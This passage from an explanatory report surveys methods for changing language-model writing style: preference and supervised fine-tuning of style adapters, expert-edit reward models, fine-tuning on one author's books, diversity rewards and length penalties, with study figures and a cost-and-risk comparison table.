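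Boggia tried to reduce a model's use of corrective contrasts in Italian, first using DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain answers. The model learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but its use of the contrast rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. Boggia then used supervised fine-tuning on the plain answers from 797 pairs, and the rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7. The second attempt also had more and better-filtered data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. DPO did suppress patterns in Gemma, where the training examples targeted single tokens.

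A rate of 1.7 is far below the human rates, about 14 in oratory and 12 in argument. Boggia therefore tried the adapter at several strengths:

| Strength (α) | Oratory | Promotional text | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 (full) | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |

At a strength of 0.75, contrasts appear in argument at almost exactly the human rate, but they disappear entirely from oratory. Boggia estimates that oratory would need a strength of about 0.4. In promotional text, a low strength made contrasts more frequent.

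Each figure comes from only 12 texts. If they averaged 300 words, the 12.3 for argument represents four or five contrasts, and with two more, the figure would no longer have matched. Boggia looked over the adapter's output and found it coherent and on topic, but did not measure content fidelity, so the adapter may have dropped or changed claims along with the contrasts.

### Learning from editors

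A ban removes a phrase without showing the model what good writing looks like. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) instead used 1,282 model-written paragraphs that experts had edited to train the Writing Quality Reward Model described earlier, along with versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B that edit drafts. An editing model lists weak passages and writes a replacement for each. A program then swaps in the replacements and leaves the rest of the draft unchanged.

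The researchers made 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts and discarded any that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked three texts from 1 (best) to 3, without knowing which was which. The version with the highest reward had an average rank of 1.58, a randomly chosen edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. A typical edit was only slightly better than the draft, so most of the improvement came from choosing among many edits. When the reward model scored one text higher than another, the writers agreed 66% of the time.

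Editing could not make up for thin content. With prompts of about 30 words, the models' median quality scores were between 4.8 and 6.6 out of 10. With 150 to 200 words of detail, the newest models reached about 7, and creative-writing students given the same detail reached 8.6. These scores come from the reward model, which the researchers had retrained on published human paragraphs with fixed high marks, so the gap between models and people may be exaggerated. This bias is less likely to affect the gain from a fuller prompt, which compares models with models.

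### Training on one author's books

Fine-tuning on a single author had a much larger effect on readers. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 versions of GPT-4o, each on one living author's complete works. Each version learned to produce the author's passages from descriptions of what happens in them.

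The trained writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared passages by people and by models without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the model's passage. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Question and readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Better written: trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Better written: general readers | 57% | 70% |
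| Closer to the author's style: trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style: general readers | 51% | 80% |

Before fine-tuning, trained writers and general readers disagreed about which passages were better written, so a developer who relied on general readers would have seen no problem. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the model's passages. Clichés helped explain why the trained writers disliked the prompted passages, but had no measurable effect after fine-tuning.

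Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. Imitations were no better for authors with more books. The test used short literary passages with the content supplied, so it doesn't show that such a model could plan a novel or write a clear notice. The researchers bought the books, but argue that training on an author's copyrighted work to imitate it should not count as fair use under US law.

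### Rewarding variety

Preference training, like most benchmarks, usually scores each answer separately, so it does not penalise repetition across answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a training method that also rewards differences between answers. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a classifier groups those with the same meaning, and the training program multiplies each answer's quality score by a score for how different it is from the others.

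As a simplified example, suppose three of four stories share a twist and score 0.8 for quality, while the fourth has its own twist and scores 0.7. Multiplying each quality score by the share of the other stories that have a different twist gives the first three 0.8 × ⅓, or about 0.27, and the fourth 0.7 × 1, or 0.7. A strange but terrible story still scores low because its quality score is low. The paper reports better results in creative writing and mathematics.

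*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) makes variety the main goal and quality a minimum requirement, so it risks favouring an acceptable story over a better but more familiar one. *RISE-RL* (2026) uses scoring criteria to guide the model's attempts during training. This made a small Qwen model's stories 5.8% more varied and improved them on every quality measure, while ordinary training on such criteria made coherence and style worse. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned for more varied answers did as well or better after later training in mathematics.

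### Removing length from the reward

The obvious way to discourage padding is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did this with a small Llama model, using the formula

`new reward = old reward − λ · (tokens / 100)`

As they raised the length penalty λ from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the confidence it expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence. Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedges, and reward models already favour confident answers.

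Reward models can also overcorrect for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five of them a correct answer to a maths problem, a much longer version of that answer, and a wrong answer of ordinary length. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long. The researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated long answers from short ones. Subtracting it reduced the effect of length without making the models less accurate. In a later test by Lamparth and colleagues, the correction led four of five reward models to pick better answers and the fifth to pick worse ones.

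*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that models trained with its length-corrected rewards lost no reasoning ability or knowledge. But the Llama model that did so badly on trivia kept its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for biases such as length, and none came with enough evidence to rule out a shift of this kind.

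### Compared with instructions and skills

| Remedy | Main cost | How to undo it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or style skill | Extra text in the prompt | Delete the text | The model ignores it, or drops needed content |
| Antislop sampler | Much slower generation with a long list | Switch it off | It removes useful phrases too |
| FTPO | A training run for each model and list | Return to the old weights | New favourites; small losses elsewhere |
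| Style adapter | Several hundred examples and one graphics processor | Set its strength to zero | Unmeasured changes in content |
| Editing model | Experts' edits, and 20 versions of each draft | Keep the first draft | The reward model picks a version that writers like less |
| Training on an author's books | About $81 per author | Use the original model | Copyright |
| New reward for length or variety | A full training run | Train again | Another fault replaces the old one |

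An instruction is the easiest remedy to correct, because its author can change a word and see the result within a minute. A mistake in a reward can persist much longer, as in OpenAI's goblin case. An instruction or skill also works with later models, though it may need new tests, while an adapter fits only the model it was made for.

Training makes more sense for large volumes of text. A company that generates a million product descriptions could pay once for an adapter and leave the style rules out of every prompt. The town library, which writes perhaps 40 notices a year, would spend longer collecting the examples than writing the notices.

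The sampler, FTPO and Boggia's adapter all target particular patterns of words, so they do little to reduce over-explanation. For example, "Staff need wages for Sunday shifts" contains no phrase worth banning, but an instruction that describes the reader may prevent such a sentence.
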